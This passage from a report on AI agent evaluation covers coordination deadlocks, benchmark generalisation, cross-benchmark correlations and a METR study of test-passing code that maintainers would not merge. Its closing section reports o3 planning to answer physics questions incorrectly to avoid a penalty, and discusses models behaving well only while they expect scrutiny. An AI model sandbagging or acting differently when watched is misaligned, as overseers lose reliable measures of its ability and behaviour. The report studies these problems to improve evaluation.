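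The first version of the paper attributed the failures to the models, stating in its title that they "struggle with simultaneous coordination". It also reported that communication didn't help. When GPT-5.2's philosophers could send one message per step, deadlocks rose from 25% to 65%, partly because each message arrived a step late. The second version varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Change | Games in deadlock |
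|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Several rounds of messages before each move | Close to 0% |
| Prompt to consider what the others will do | 5% |
| Prompt to randomise when to take a fork | 0% |
| Prompt with a rule for which fork to take first, depending on the seat | 0% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

Hasan and BusiReddyGari now attribute the failure to the protocol, meaning the rules and messages around the model. The new results do refute the broad claim that these models can't coordinate. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini deadlocked at very different rates under the same protocol, so the model matters too. The seat rule also supplies the solution, so the 0% shows that Gemini can follow such a rule but not whether it could invent one. Adding philosophers makes the puzzle easier, since even random players never deadlocked in 30 games with ten. To use the 90% or the 0% to predict how deployed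 agents will behave, one would need to know whether those agents will have a rule or time to negotiate.

### New cases of the same task

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested whether their agents' improvements to the flight-delay program would last. The hidden flights in the original test and the labelled flights that the agents used to check their work all came from 2006. The researchers retrained all 464 scored programs as before and applied them to a million flights from 2007.

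For the 446 programs that followed the rules, the gain over the starting code fell by two thirds, from 0.0280 on the 2006 flights to 0.0092 on the 2007 flights. None of them scored below the starting code on the 2006 flights, but 33 did on the 2007 flights. The starting code itself scored slightly higher on the 2007 flights, so the drop was not simply due to those flights being harder to predict. The larger model's advantage also shrank, from 0.0091 to 0.0027.

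The researchers did not test why the gains shrank, but the agents had probably adapted their programs to patterns specific to 2006. Hiding the test data kept the agents from fitting their programs to individual test flights, but they could still fit them to that year. To predict future performance, an evaluator should therefore hold back test data from a later period.

Changing the test cases can also change how models rank. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), agents played text games repeatedly to discover hidden rules. One condition repeated the same version of a game, while the other changed the characters, objects or layout but kept the rules. Among seven models with the same scaffold, Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the version repeated (4.90 points per game) but second slowest when it changed (2.23). Qwen 3.8 Max went from slowest (3.16) to fastest (3.57).

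Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion about rankings, but behavior recorded in the logs could plausibly explain the differences. In a game with changing bosses, Claude Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses, while Sonnet 5 tested preferences afresh with each new boss. Some agents kept choosing the same position on a menu after the menu had changed.

### Why did a small model win at Parallel?

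In ParallelOPM, gpt-5.4-nano solved all three of its runs, o3 solved two and o3-mini solved none, which surprised Maram. At least five explanations are possible, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What further tests would show |
|---|---|
| Luck | The gap shrinks with more runs on Level 8 |
| Level 8 happens to suit nano | The gap remains on Level 8 but disappears on other levels |
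| Nano saw similar puzzles in training | The gap shrinks on new boards with unfamiliar rules and names |
| The prompt and tools suit nano | The gap shrinks when each model gets its own settings |
| Nano is better at coordinating threads | The gap remains in all these tests |

Luck could easily explain the gap between nano and o3. If o3's true success rate were 90% and nano's 80%, then in about 14% of such studies nano would still solve all three runs while o3 failed at least one. Luck is less likely to explain the gap between nano and o3-mini, but the evidence is still limited. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of small video games, reports several pairs of models in which one won all five runs on a level and the other won none. None of these differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

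Maram argues in *Evaluating OpenAI's GPT Models Through a Game* that nano's few placements and minimal revisions don't look like luck. They are evidence against random placement, but a model would play the same way if the level suited it or if it had trained on similar puzzles, both of which Maram acknowledges as possible. Maram also suggests that o3-mini and gpt-5.4 generate text in fundamentally different ways, but cites no evidence. Thinking made up most of the output of both nano (85%) and o3-mini (97%).

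How surprising the result is also depends on what one expected. Maram predicted that gpt-5.4 would rank below o3-mini, an older and smaller model, and the study includes no table of benchmark scores for all eleven models. If newer small models generally outperform older reasoning models on tasks with many tool calls, the result is not very surprising.

An evaluator could separate the explanations by repeating Level 8, adding the other five levels and then spending most of the budget on generated boards. A program could vary the grid, the tracks and the number of threads, and build each board around a known solution so that it is solvable. An exhaustive checker would remove doubts about the verdicts. Running each model once on 100 boards would give 100 runs per model, more than the 82 needed to distinguish a 60% success rate from an 80% one. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the 200 runs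 would cost about $200 with caching if each were like the earlier 40-turn example.

Such a study would have to use current models, because OpenAI is retiring the older ones. It could show whether a smaller model can beat a larger one at these puzzles, but the reason for the original ranking may never be certain.

### Do game scores predict other scores?

In *Game2Real-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 1,000 questions about generated visual games and 400 about real images and videos. The models' overall scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.935, where 1 means that the scores rise together perfectly and 0 means that they have no such relation.

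Other papers also compare models' results on one test with their results on another. *The Token Games* (2026), in which models set puzzles for one another, compares their ratings with scores on SWE-Bench Pro. *AI GameStore* (2026) compares performance in games made for people with a general index of model ability, and *LLM CHESS* (2025) compares chess ratings with scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. *AgentVQA* (2026) compares results on questions about spatial planning with results on the physical tasks in SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) compares results on a card-sorting test, in which the sorting rule keeps changing, with results on a task-switching benchmark.

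The table adds approximate 95% intervals, calculated by converting each correlation *r* to z = artanh(r), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and converting back. For *The Token Games* and *LLM CHESS*, n is inferred from the reported p-values.

| Comparison | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual games and real images (Liu and colleagues) | 25 | 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
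| Planning questions and interactive tasks (*AgentVQA*) | 12 | 0.90 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| Puzzle duels and software bugs (*The Token Games*) | 14 | 0.72 | 0.31 to 0.90 |
| Human games and a general index (*AI GameStore*) | 7 | 0.94 | 0.64 to 0.99 |
| Chess and programming problems (*LLM CHESS*) | 7 | 0.69 | −0.14 to 0.95 |
| Card sorting and task switching (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*) | 10 | 0.24 | −0.46 to 0.76 |

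Scores can correlate strongly across a wide range of models but only weakly among the best ones. The models in *Game2Real-Bench* range from tiny open-weight systems to GPT-5.6 Sol. With the four categories weighted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 72 to 57 on the games but trailed it by 59 to 61 on the real images. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 50 on the games and 58 on the real images, so the game scores would have been little help in choosing among these three.

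Correlations found in a few models can also vanish when researchers add more models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares two safety benchmarks that seemed to rank seven models in roughly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Testing many pairs of benchmarks also makes a chance correlation more likely. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) compares several games with 20 benchmarks and reports that performance on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban correlates strongly with performance on maths and coding. That result would be more convincing if it held for a new set of models.

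The card-sorting paper found a correlation of 0.86 between the average of its own tests and the average of 11 other benchmarks, yet the two tests of mental flexibility barely agreed. The paper attributes this to the different demands they place on a model. That is plausible, but it means two tests with the same label may measure different things. *APTBench* (2025) found mostly negative correlations between general tests and agent benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench. In *AgentVQA*, general tests had correlations of only 0.44 to 0.67 with the agent ranking, well below the 0.90 for the closely matched pair. Similar demands therefore seem to matter more than general difficulty in whether one test predicts results on another.

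A correlation also doesn't show that experience with a game helps with other tasks. When Liu and colleagues put one solved game before each real-world question, the accuracy of four models fell by an average of 1.34 points. Accuracy rose by 4.89 points on questions about constraints but fell by 4.92 points on questions about fine visual details.

Agents' rankings may carry over better than their scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found this across eight agent benchmarks by using results on some tasks to predict results on others. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel (2026) argues that even rankings don't carry over when the settings differ enough, and proposes judging agent configurations by how well their rank in a test predicts their rank elsewhere. Patel has designed a pilot study of this idea.

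### From passing tests to useful work

For programming agents, one direct check is whether the people responsible for a project would accept the code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put this question to four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.)

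The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five models from 2024 and 2025 had written for 95 tasks, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which raised a rate of 34% to 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers still would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Across the models, adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

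Some rejections concerned style or a project's coding standards. In other cases the change broke other code or failed to fix the original problem, so the tests had missed real errors.

The gap is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain. METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which comes from a sample of 47 and could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The agents had one attempt and no feedback from reviewers, whereas human developers usually revise their work. METR therefore does not conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it warns that newer models might do better.

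Tests can also reject valid work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from real projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change. The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed changes that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on 1 of 27 tasks. On this benchmark, undeserved passes seem to be the larger problem.

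Even acceptable code may not make people more productive. In a METR trial from early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers, although the best models could already complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR's *February 2026 progress report* finds that newer models speed developers up. The size of the gain is unclear because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study, which probably made the measured gain too small.

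*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compares changes in seven benchmark scores with changes in people's ratings of an agent on similar work. The correlation was 0.66 when Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but −0.11 when GPT-5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4. Both figures are exploratory and rest on few data points, but they suggest that how well benchmark changes match changes in user ratings can depend on which models are compared.

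Researchers can also start from finished work. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI had merged into its Codex repository and had three AI models estimate how long an engineer without AI tools would need to reproduce each one. By these estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' days produced more than 24 hours of work. This method covers work that someone wanted, but it relies on models to estimate the hours and leaves out rejected work.

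### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Kirgis and colleagues list deliberate underperformance among the reasons a score can be too low. They quote reasoning in which o3 expected a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and planned to answer incorrectly. Recognising a test could also make a model look better, for example if it follows rules more carefully when it expects someone to check.

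Success in a test is good evidence of ability if the checker is sound and the model had no shortcut, because a model can't solve a hard puzzle without some way of finding the solution. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because a model can fail on purpose. Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because a model that is able to break a rule may follow it only while it expects scrutiny.

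Closed environments are often easy to recognise as tests. They may contain invented companies, unusually tidy files or, as in ParallelOPM, a command named `submit` and a prompt that explains the evaluation criteria. An evaluator can run the same task with and without these signs and compare how often the agent succeeds or breaks a rule. A clear difference would show that the signs affect the agent's behaviour, but finding no difference would be less informative because the model might have recognised both versions as tests. Evaluators can also compare the results with records from ordinary use that people have agreed to share.
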